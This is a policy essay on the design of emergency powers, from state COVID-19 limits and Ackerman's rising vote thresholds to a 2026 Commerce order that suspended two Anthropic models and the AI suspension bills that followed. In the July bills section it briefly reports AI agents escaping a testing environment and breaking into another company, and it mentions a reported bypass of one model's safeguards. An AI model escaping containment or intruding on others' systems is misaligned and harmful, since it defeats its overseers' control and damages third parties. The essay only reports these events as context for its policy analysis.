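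Republicans compared the proposal to COVID-era policies, and their leader in the state house urged Shapiro to withdraw it. *Josh Shapiro’s measles response — and its backlash — reignites COVID-19 fury* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Stacy Garrity, his Republican opponent in the 2026 election, said it would make "draconian COVID-era restrictions blush". One senator cited the 2021 vote to limit the governor's powers (Turner, *Questions raised about Shapiro’s ‘measles-associated’ deaths*, 2026). Representative Jill Cooper feared that officials could question pupils without their parents' knowledge, and the department declined to tell reporters whether it planned to. Arvind Venkat, a Democratic legislator and emergency doctor, thought public comment could improve that part of the proposal.

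Shasta County, California, shows that opponents of COVID-19 mandates can still use strong measures in a later outbreak. The county had removed a health officer who tried to enforce state rules during the pandemic. The current health officer, James Mu, had signed a letter against COVID-19 vaccine mandates. When measles came, his department traced contacts, and exposed pupils quarantined at home. California had also kept strict vaccine laws, so Mu had the authority as well as the staff to respond.

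None of these explanations accounts for how many people were already susceptible. In the 2025–26 school year, 92.4 percent of US kindergartners had received the measles vaccine, down from 95.2 percent in 2019–20. Communities with vaccination rates well below the average can have a large outbreak even with a capable health department.

Experts still disagree about how much the lost authority matters. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law at Georgetown University, told NPR that the country was "in a much weaker position". James Hodge, who directs a public health law center at Arizona State University, was content with laws that add accountability to the most restrictive measures. Both can be right because the laws differ so much. A Kansas law ended law enforcement's duty to help enforce health orders, but the state's health secretary can still order isolation and quarantine, according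 to ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

Montana's restriction is more worrying. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Public Health Authority*, local health boards there may not use emergency orders to separate people who are not yet ill but whom officials reasonably believe to be infected or exposed. Those are the people a measles quarantine is meant to separate. Unless state officials step in or another legal power applies, a Montana county with an outbreak would have to rely on exposed families to stay home voluntarily.

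## Designing emergency powers that survive a backlash

Most of the limits that states passed in 2021 were reactions to the emergency they had just been through. A legislature that writes its law between emergencies can aim for a power that officials can use quickly and that later legislators will be willing to leave in place. Robert Gatter, in *Resecuring Public Health Powers*, a presentation on a model law he helped to draft, treats this as the main legal lesson of COVID-19. He argues that when part of the public is frustrated with emergency orders, it attacks the statutes that authorize them.

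Nearly every design lets a governor or president act first and requires approval or reasons later. Designers disagree widely about how long the executive may act alone. ALEC's *Statement of Principles to Inform Emergency Management Acts* would allow 30 to 45 days at most, and other proposals range from one week to 90 days.

The next choice is whether an order lapses unless legislators renew it, as in Kentucky, or continues until they end it, as health orders do in Ohio. A sunset clause fails if the governor can declare the same emergency again, as governors did in Wisconsin and Michigan until the courts stopped them.

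### Rising vote thresholds

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed raising the majority needed to renew emergency powers as an emergency went on. He was writing about terrorism, mainly about the power to detain people without the usual evidence. An emergency would lapse after a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it was not, unless a majority approved it. That approval would last two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

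Ackerman thought that repeated votes by a bare majority would make emergency rule seem normal. Hardly any legislature can keep 80 percent of its members in agreement for long, so an emergency under his rule is likely to be temporary from the start. A president who knows he will need the other party's votes also has a reason to use the powers with restraint, and his own party can't easily campaign as the country's savior. Legislators who voted for the emergency in the first panic could vote against it later without looking weak.

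He saw that this would also tempt a president to hide abuses from the people whose votes he needed, so he would give opposition members the chair and most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. To deal with a president who lets an emergency lapse and declares another, he would keep the high threshold in place and lower it by one step every two months.

Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to the particular numbers. The larger problem is that his scheme suits a threat that fades. He expected public fear to subside after an attack, and the case for detention to weaken with it. A pandemic can be worse in its eighth month than in its first, and by then just over a fifth of the legislators could end the response.

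### One order under three designs

Suppose a governor orders large indoor venues to close on 1 June. The legislature adjourned in April and will not meet again until January unless she calls a special session. The order expires on its 30th day, 30 June. The table compares three rules for what happens next. The first is Kentucky's, the second adapts a draft of the model law that Gatter worked on, and the third adds Ackerman's thresholds after the first 30 days.

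| Rule for renewal | If she never calls legislators back | If they meet and most oppose the order | If 55 percent keep supporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature must ratify | Ends 30 June | Ends 30 June | Continues as long as they vote for it |
| Governor renews on a new written record | Ends 30 June | Continues unless they can override a veto | Continues as long as she renews it |
| Rising thresholds | Ends 30 June | Ends 30 June | Ends 31 August |

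Under ratification, the governor needs the legislature to approve the closure by 30 June. Kentucky's legislators passed their extension in one day in September 2021, so she could call a session in the last week of June. If the vote fails, the venues open on 1 July, and a rule like Kentucky's stops her from closing them again for the same emergency.

Under the second design, she writes a new record of the evidence by 30 June and renews the order until 30 July. She must also let legislators meet during the first five days of the new term, from 1 to 5 July. They may use those days to question her or to pass a bill, which she can veto. She can repeat these steps on 30 July, 29 August and so on into the next year. The draft actually allowed 90 days, so she would not have needed to do any of this until 29 August.

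Under the third, a simple majority can extend the order to 31 August, 60 percent can extend it to 31 October, and 70 percent can extend it to the end of the year. If her party held 62 of every 100 seats, it could renew the order alone until 31 October. After that it would need eight votes from the other party, and from January onward it would need 18.

Pacific Legal Foundation's *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020) is a stricter model bill, under which statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights expire unless legislators ratify them. In a summary of its recommendations, Pacific Legal Foundation (2020) proposes a limit of seven days if the legislature is neither sitting nor called back. Under that limit, the venues in the example would reopen on 8 June. Gatter describes ALEC's version of the bill as allowing seven days when the legislature is sitting and 30 when it is not. The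 foundation's limit pushes a governor to summon legislators at once, while the version Gatter describes would let her act without them for a month.

### Written reasons, court review and lists

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft model statutes, approved its Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act in July 2023. Under the final text, as summarized in Hawaii's *2023 Report of the Commission to Promote Uniform Legislation*, every declaration and order has an expiry date. A governor can renew either without legislators' approval but must make a new record to do so.

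In the draft that Gatter presented, the drafters tried to fix weaknesses that courts had found in older laws. A statute that only says "reasonable and necessary" is open to the objections that defeated Governor Whitmer and the CDC, while a list of specific powers may leave out one that the next emergency requires. The drafters therefore combined the two approaches, listing 20 purposes for which a governor may issue orders and adding a general power to reduce the emergency's risks and effects. A governor would have to weigh six factors and publish the record behind each order. The draft also exempted these orders from rulemaking, the procedure that Wisconsin's health department lost *Palm* for skipping.

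The list would protect the orders that the drafters foresaw. A sweeping order that rested only on the general power would still be exposed.

Gatter explains that *Wolf v. Scarnati* led the drafters not to let legislators end an emergency by resolution. They relied on political pressure instead, which is why legislators get the five days.

Diller (*Governors Slightly More Bound*, 2024) calls the act a disappointment because it still lets governors rule indefinitely with few restrictions. He thinks any politically competent governor could evade its "soft procedural requirements". He considers it a step backward for states that have already reformed their laws, but probably an improvement for states that have not and whose governors hold broad powers. He is right that a written record does little by itself, since a governor's lawyers can produce one for almost any order. The record becomes useful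 when someone sues, because a judge can then check the order against the evidence the governor claimed to have.

The model bills differ on how strictly courts should review emergency orders. Under Gatter's draft, a court could strike down an order that was arbitrary, rested on a legal or procedural error, or lacked substantial evidence. Pacific Legal Foundation's bill is stricter, requiring orders to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose and providing for expedited review. Florida has a similarly strict rule for local health orders. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Modernizing Public Health Emergency Powers Laws*, local officials there must show that a narrower policy would not be enough, and their orders last only seven days.

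Quick judicial review is not always thorough. Ackerman describes a cycle in which judges give the government more leeway during a crisis and regret it afterward. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Legal opinion later turned against the decision, but Congress did not compensate the people who had been detained until 1988, more than 40 years after the war. Courts are more useful against an order in its fourth month than in its first week, so review works best alongside an expiry date that forces the government to justify the order again.

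### Renewal votes in Britain and Israel

Britain's *Coronavirus Act*, which became law on 25 March 2020, combined a two-year sunset with a vote every six months. Ministers had to ask the House of Commons to agree that the act's temporary provisions "should not yet expire". If MPs refused, the provisions would end within 21 days. The government had offered the vote as a compromise to MPs worried about the bill's intrusiveness (de Londras, 2021, *Six-Monthly Votes on the Coronavirus Act 2020*).

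The Commons voted to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Fowler (2021), in *Coronavirus Act renewal*, explains that the House's rules normally capped the debate at 90 minutes and that the Speaker would not allow amendments, so members had to keep all the provisions or none. The Bingham Centre, a rule-of-law institute, concluded that in practice the Commons had only one option.

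*Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020* (Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras, 2021) examines the second vote. The three-and-a-half-hour debate also had to cover several other motions, including new lockdown rules. Members got the government's 68-page report three days beforehand. The government said in the report that it would drop two sets of regulations on keeping fingerprints and DNA, and one member welcomed this in the debate. The government corrected the report during the next recess, and one set stayed in force.

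The 21 days were supposed to make refusal safe by giving Parliament time to pass replacements for any provisions it wanted to keep. Dawn Butler, a Labour member, had drafted a replacement bill. The health secretary instead told members that they would lose protection from eviction, virtual court hearings and full sick pay, as if the provisions would end immediately.

The act also mattered less than its reputation suggested. By October 2021, only 26 of the 513 statutory instruments on COVID-19 had been made under it. Ministers had imposed the lockdowns and mask rules under a 1984 public health act that had no such renewal vote. A renewal rule does little if the government can do the same things, or harsher ones, under a law without one.

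The process still had some effect. Ministers dropped a dozen provisions around the March 2021 vote, including one that had let councils reduce social care. Fowler thinks they did so partly to reassure members before asking them to keep the rest. Counting only the votes would miss this effect. British ministers also had a duty to bring a motion to the floor, whereas for decades Congress skipped the six-monthly reviews required by the National Emergencies Act.

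A renewal rule can be weak if renewal never gets harder, as in Israel, which has been under an official state of emergency since its founding in 1948. Ackerman noted in 2004 that an emergency there could last only a year, but that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could renew it indefinitely by a simple majority.

### The PATRIOT Act's expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, has been a long test of whether expiry dates end emergency powers. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and secret court orders for business records. Congress extended those dates four times between 2009 and 2011.

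In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The provisions were next due to expire on 1 June 2015. Senators who objected to the program blocked a simple renewal, and the provisions lapsed for a day. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and restored the provisions until late 2019. After one more extension, they lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The government could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

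Most of the powers thus became permanent at the first serious deadline, and the remaining two lasted more than 18 years. The renewals before 2013 can fairly be described as habit. But the 2015 deadline let opponents win by preventing a vote, which they could not have done against a permanent law. The deadline was not the only pressure on Congress. Opponents also had something new to object to, and a federal appeals court had ruled that May that the statute did not authorize the program. The case fits Ackerman's view that legislators need the facts as well as a vote.

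### Whether shared responsibility reduces backlash

Drafters often hope that a legislature will be less eager to punish an emergency response it has approved. Gatter calls court review and the chance for legislators to meet at each renewal a "safety valve" that makes repeal of the statute less likely, but he offers no data. The idea is plausible because legislators who voted for an order share the blame for it, and people who hate the order can lobby for a change without abolishing the power.

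The events of 2020 and 2021 give little support to the idea that involving legislators protects emergency powers from later cuts. Kentucky's legislature approved Governor Beshear's declaration in March 2020 and cut his powers less than a year later. Michigan's legislature extended Governor Whitmer's emergency once, then refused, and she lost powers under two statutes in the fight that followed. The counts by Davis and colleagues imply that at least ten of the 25 states that passed new limits had given legislators some role before the pandemic.

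This evidence mostly concerns weak forms of sharing. Legislators who can terminate an emergency don't have to vote for it, so they could complain for months without taking responsibility. A better test would be whether states that required a vote on extensions before 2020 cut powers afterward more or less often than similar states that did not. But only about eight states required such a vote, and party control would confound the comparison. Britain's votes don't answer the question either, because a government with a majority in Parliament was never likely to lose its powers there.

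### Delay, refusal and cover

The Network for Public Health Law's *Proposed Limits on Public Health Authority Dangerous for Public Health* (2021) objects that health agencies can act faster than legislatures. According to the paper, local leaders in early America appointed a committee to issue orders only after an outbreak had begun, which was slow and deadly. This is a serious argument against making officials wait for permission. It has some force against a seven-day limit, but much less against a vote after 30 days. Legislators could also adopt a fast-track procedure that guarantees a vote by the deadline and prevents committees from delaying it.

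Partisan refusal is harder to design around. Under a ratification rule, a majority hostile to the governor can end an order without holding a vote that its members would have to defend. A guaranteed vote would at least record how each legislator voted. Rising thresholds make the problem worse because they let a minority end an order, and state legislators divided sharply by party over pandemic powers. A committee that acts while the full legislature is away, as a bill in the Texas Legislature (2023) proposed, shortens the delay but leaves a few members of the majority party in control. It may also face the constitutional objections that defeated the Indiana and Wisconsin committees.

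Legislative approval can also protect a bad order, because a challenger can no longer argue that the governor usurped the legislature's power, and the governor can point to the vote. David Davis, a Conservative member of the House of Commons, warned in 2020 that members facing an all-or-nothing motion would pass the bad provisions along with the good and become a "rubber stamp". Kentucky's legislators avoided this in September 2021 by going through the governor's measures one by one.

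## The June 2026 order against two AI models and the bills that followed

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Congress had never created an emergency power for AI, so the department used an export-control law. Six weeks later, two of the congressmen who had questioned the order introduced bills that would let the government suspend AI models.

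### The order and the law behind it

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They shared one underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, after the government learned of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His letter required the company, until further notice, to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

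Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

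The order did not mention American users. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick to justify using it. They understood that he had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license without setting a general rule. The act requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies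 an emerging technology, and the members asked whether he had skipped both steps. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

The more basic legal doubt was whether using an AI model counts as exporting it. Customers usually reach a model over the internet while it runs on the company's servers, and experts told Reuters that export regulations do not control this remote access. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that makes the same point about foreigners who use a model on American servers. The sentence Bloomberg quoted from the letter covers exports and transfers but doesn't mention use. Anthropic could perhaps have read that sentence narrowly, but it would have risked prosecution.

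The order also contradicted the administration's own policy. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the weakness narrow, said the letter gave no specifics, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its main product, but other people also had reasons to be suspicious of the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled in August that the blacklisting was unlawful, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's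 Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That case was separate and doesn't prove that Lutnick acted from the same motive.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI limited the release after discussions with the administration, not under a published order.

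Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cited a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic listed its commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

- Government testers would get expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.
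- It would quickly tell officials about significant ways around those safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with officials and other companies toward a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also tightened the safeguard, which meant blocking more harmless requests. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government. The rest may be sensible, but the company agreed to it while its best products were off the market, and no published rule set the terms.

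### The reactions

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Nine days later Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

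Legion argued that no statute could support the order. It said the emergency economic law behind Trump's tariffs could not, because that law exempts informational materials, and it also invoked the major questions doctrine. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. The case therefore did not settle whether the order was legal, and the department can still claim the power.

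Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August (U.S. senators, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real but objected to a secret and unpredictable process. They asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days, including how a company could rebut the government's evidence or appeal, and what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

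Their main practical argument was that customers who fear a sudden shutdown will switch to Chinese models. Their evidence was thin. A Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior. The worry is still plausible for any company that builds its business on one model, as Legion had.

All of these critics still wanted the government to have some power to intervene. The senators called for a law that would let it "act quickly when genuine risks arise". Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

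### The bills of July

The case for a new power became stronger in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. An export order aimed at foreign customers would not have helped, because the break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing and the agents used an unreleased model as well as a public one.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its text is dated 22 July. The next day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Obernolte and Lieu had both signed the House letter questioning the June order. The FRONTIER Act is 74 pages long, so its sponsors had probably written most of it before the break-in became public.

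Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which The News International describes in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The table compares the emergency clauses with the June order.

| | Who decides | Threshold | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Commerce secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | "Until further notice" | Lawsuit, dropped before a ruling |
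| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 45 days, then 90-day orders that can be renewed | Department hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Emergencies such as loss of control, with details left to an agency | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent threat of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act | Unclear | A judge rules before any suspension |

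Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. The secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, even before the model leaves the laboratory. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order could be limited to certain users or uses, and would have to include a timeline for compliance. With a few days' notice in June, Anthropic might have found a way to keep serving Americans.

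Lieu's bill would give the power to Homeland Security, and an agency within the department would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. It would also require developers to build a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having one and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The other proposals lack this requirement, and an order to stop a model is useless if its developer can't shut it down.

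A risk counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act only if the harm could come from one of a few causes, including help with making a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. The June case would probably not have qualified if Anthropic was right about how minor the weakness was. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk that exists today might count as imminent even if the harm is years away.

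**Duration and review.** If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order that day based only on a preliminary judgment that the risk was imminent. He could have skipped advance notice if the danger was too urgent for it. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to request a hearing. If it had done so on the last day, Lutnick would have had until 22 July to rule. He would have had the burden of proof but could have chosen the hearing officer. The order would have lapsed by 27 July unless he replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order issued that day would have lasted until 25 October, and he could have renewed it for 90 days at a time, with new findings for each renewal.

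Under the bill, Anthropic could not have gone to court before a final order, except to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. The real shutdown ended after 18 days, so a company in the same position might never see a judge. The bill's sponsors could fix this serious weakness by allowing a quick court hearing on a provisional order while the order stays in force.

To address the workaround that governors used in Wisconsin and Michigan, the bill would bar the secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days but would not vote on renewals.

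The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk and bar any federal official, "including the President", from doing so any other way. It would conflict with Lieu's bill, because another law could authorize such a restriction only if it referred expressly to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. An administration could still try export controls by giving a different reason. Lutnick's stated reason in June was the risk that foreign militaries would get the models, so the Act might not have stopped him.

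Anthropic's draft goes further by barring every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. The company has an obvious interest in this, since it had just lost sales of its best models to an order from a cabinet secretary, and its bill would make another such order very hard to issue. As one of the companies the law would regulate, it also gains from a high threshold. But its threshold is close to the one in the House bill, and putting a judge in charge is a reasonable answer to what happened in June. The drawback is delay, because even though judges can sometimes act within days, that may be fast enough for a weakness in a product but not for an agent that is already attacking other companies' computers.

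Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes something in between. A new agency would review an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency got independent confirmation and published written reasons within 30 days. For smaller problems, the agency could require a software fix or closer monitoring instead of a shutdown. He points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, has only about 30 staff. Even with all the authority in the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could still depend on companies to explain how dangerous a rival's model is.

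### The Defense Production Act

The government could also use an older law, the Defense Production Act, on AI companies. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Biden used its information-gathering provisions, in Title VII, to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, in an order that has since been rescinded.

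On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, probably meaning the much stronger powers in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that these powers let the president put government orders ahead of others, force companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods and services on conditions he sets. Officials routinely use the power to prioritize orders, but they have hardly used the allocation power since the 1950s, apart from medical supplies during COVID-19.

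Whether the act could force Anthropic to drop its limits on military use depends on whether those limits are part of the product. If they are only contract terms, the government would be buying an existing model on different terms. If they are part of the product, the government would be demanding something Anthropic doesn't sell, which the act doesn't clearly allow. An order to retrain the model would be even harder to defend and might violate the company's freedom of speech.

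These powers mainly let the government make companies supply things, while the July bills would let it make them stop. A president might argue that the allocation power also lets him withhold a model from some users, but that reading would stretch a law written for scarce materials. The FRONTIER Act would bar that use where the reason was an imminent catastrophe.

Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act, and the extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote ran only through September 2026. Each renewal lets Congress settle how the act applies to AI. Supporters of broad powers can argue that the government may need a capable model in a war and can't wait for a new law. Republicans called even Biden's reporting rules overreach, and Hegseth's threat gave Democrats a reason to want limits as well. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites,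 thinks that if Congress wants companies to make products they don't normally supply, it should state this clearly in the act. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set rules for military AI directly.

### After the November elections

Bills that don't pass before the new, Democratic-controlled Congress meets in January will expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest future. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It was aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section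 Summary*. The new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also need to be reintroduced. Lieu will be in the majority, and Moran co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety that plans to help write bills. Anthropic's draft would need a sponsor in Congress, and Democrats have resisted its plan to override state laws. John Thune, the Republican leader, supports a separate Senate draft but will lose his majority in January.

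Democrats may be reluctant to give Lutnick's office more power, because they plan to investigate its decisions on chip exports to China. Trump could also veto any bill, and Democrats can't override a veto without Republican votes. He has a reason to veto the FRONTIER Act, because it limits the president.

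## Whether to use AI emergency powers sparingly

Officials who hold an AI emergency power will have to decide how readily to use it. If AI keeps improving quickly, several emergencies could come within a few years. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than six weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. If legislators or judges take away a power after one emergency, officials won't have it in the next, which may be worse. The argument for restraint is that officials should handle a minor emergency by gentler means, or let it pass, so that they keep their authority for a major one.

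### A choice over two emergencies

A simple calculation makes the argument precise. Suppose an emergency has begun and officials can issue a forceful order. Four quantities matter:

- **b** is the benefit of acting now instead of holding back.
- **r** is the probability that a second emergency follows.
- **d** is how much acting now adds to the probability that the power is gone by then.
- **L** is the loss if the second emergency comes and officials lack the power.

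Officials might lose the power even if they hold back, with some probability p. The expected later loss is then r × p × L if they hold back and r × (p + d) × L if they act. Acting therefore adds r × d × L to the expected loss, so officials should hold back if the benefit of acting, b, is smaller than that.

If r = 0.5, d = 0.3 and L = $10 billion, the product is $1.5 billion, so an order is worth issuing only if it prevents more than $1.5 billion of harm now. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published such a calculation for AI. The table changes d and keeps r and L the same.

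| d | Expected later cost of acting ($ billion) | Should officials issue an order that prevents $1 billion of harm now? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | Break-even |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | No |

A negative d means that using the power makes it safer.

Rapid progress in AI strengthens the case for restraint, because a later emergency involving more capable models could do far more damage. If L is 100 instead of 10, a d of 0.02 reaches break-even in the table's example. But no official could tell a d of 0.02 from zero or a small negative number, so as the stakes grow, the case for restraint depends more on a quantity nobody can measure.

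### Who has argued for restraint

Writers on AI have mostly made the narrower argument that old laws shouldn't be stretched. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) comes closest to the idea of saving a power for later. Baker, a former military judge, thought the Defense Production Act's most extraordinary tools, such as the power to allocate goods, might be better kept for a war or for another country's sudden breakthrough in AI. In the meantime, he wanted a public debate about the act so that officials would find its gaps early and not hesitate to use it when needed. He was concerned with readiness, not with the risk that Congress would take the power away.

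Five weeks before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, warned the administration not to stretch the same act "past its breaking point". They also doubted that courts would let it use the emergency economic law behind Trump's tariffs to make vetting of models mandatory. They proposed that companies voluntarily give the Commerce Department's testing center two or three weeks with a new model before releasing it. If the testers found a serious hacking risk, the federal cybersecurity agency could draw on an existing fund to help vulnerable organizations prepare. This plan would use almost no authority, but it would not help if a company refused or a danger appeared after release.

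One AI measure has already led to a call to cut the power it relied on. When President Biden based his reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, said he had overreached and set a problematic precedent. Kimbrell, an analyst at Americans for Prosperity, argued in The Hill that Congress should consider letting the act lapse in 2025 unless it made major reforms. He said that treating AI as an emergency "fabricates a never-ending crisis". Congress later extended the act, so the power remained after Biden's order ended, and the defense secretary could still threaten Anthropic with it in 2026. This is a single case and the reporting duties were light, but it suggests a small d.

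*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the most developed case for keeping options open. It argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI now while building the expertise, information and legal authority to regulate it later. This differs from simply saving a power for later, because governments would spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. But the need to prepare is a better reason for restraint. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so the same order may do more good in 2029 than in 2026, though waiting helps much less if the government doesn't use the time to prepare.

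Most people who write about AI emergencies worry about having too little power. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarizes a report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants response capabilities in place before "the next major incident". Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, wants international bodies to have ready-made tools for a crisis.

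Simulations could test the argument for restraint. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four separate runs of an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council faced the same AI crisis. A more useful exercise for this question would give the same players a second crisis after Congress and the courts had reacted to how they handled the first.

### Whether holding back protects a power

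The argument assumes that officials who use a power gently are more likely to keep it. The state record offers little support for this, since party control predicted which governors lost powers better than the strictness of their orders did. The closest thing to an estimate of d comes from Birkhead and colleagues, who found that stricter orders had almost no effect for Democratic governors and an uncertain 12-point effect for Republican governors with a Republican legislature. A d of 0.12 would lower the threshold in the example from $1.5 billion to $0.6 billion. But every governor in the study's comparison had declared an emergency, so the comparison can't show what would have happened to a governor who never used the power.

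A hostile Congress would take longer to cut back federal emergency powers than a hostile state legislature would take to cut back state ones, because Congress can rarely override a veto. The exception is a power that expires unless Congress renews it, as most of the Defense Production Act does.

Courts can cut back a power without the president's agreement, and using a power sparingly might even hurt the government in court. The Supreme Court has counted long disuse against the government, so a power that officials use routinely is easier to defend. Baker reports that the Defense Department alone uses the Defense Production Act's power to put its orders first more than 300,000 times a year, and that Congress has reauthorized the act 53 times. This suggests that small, ordinary uses protect a power, and that a dramatic first use under a doubtful statute puts it at risk. If Legion LegalTech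 had not dropped its suit over the June order, a judge might have ruled that export law doesn't cover models that customers use remotely, which would have made that law harder for every later administration to use.

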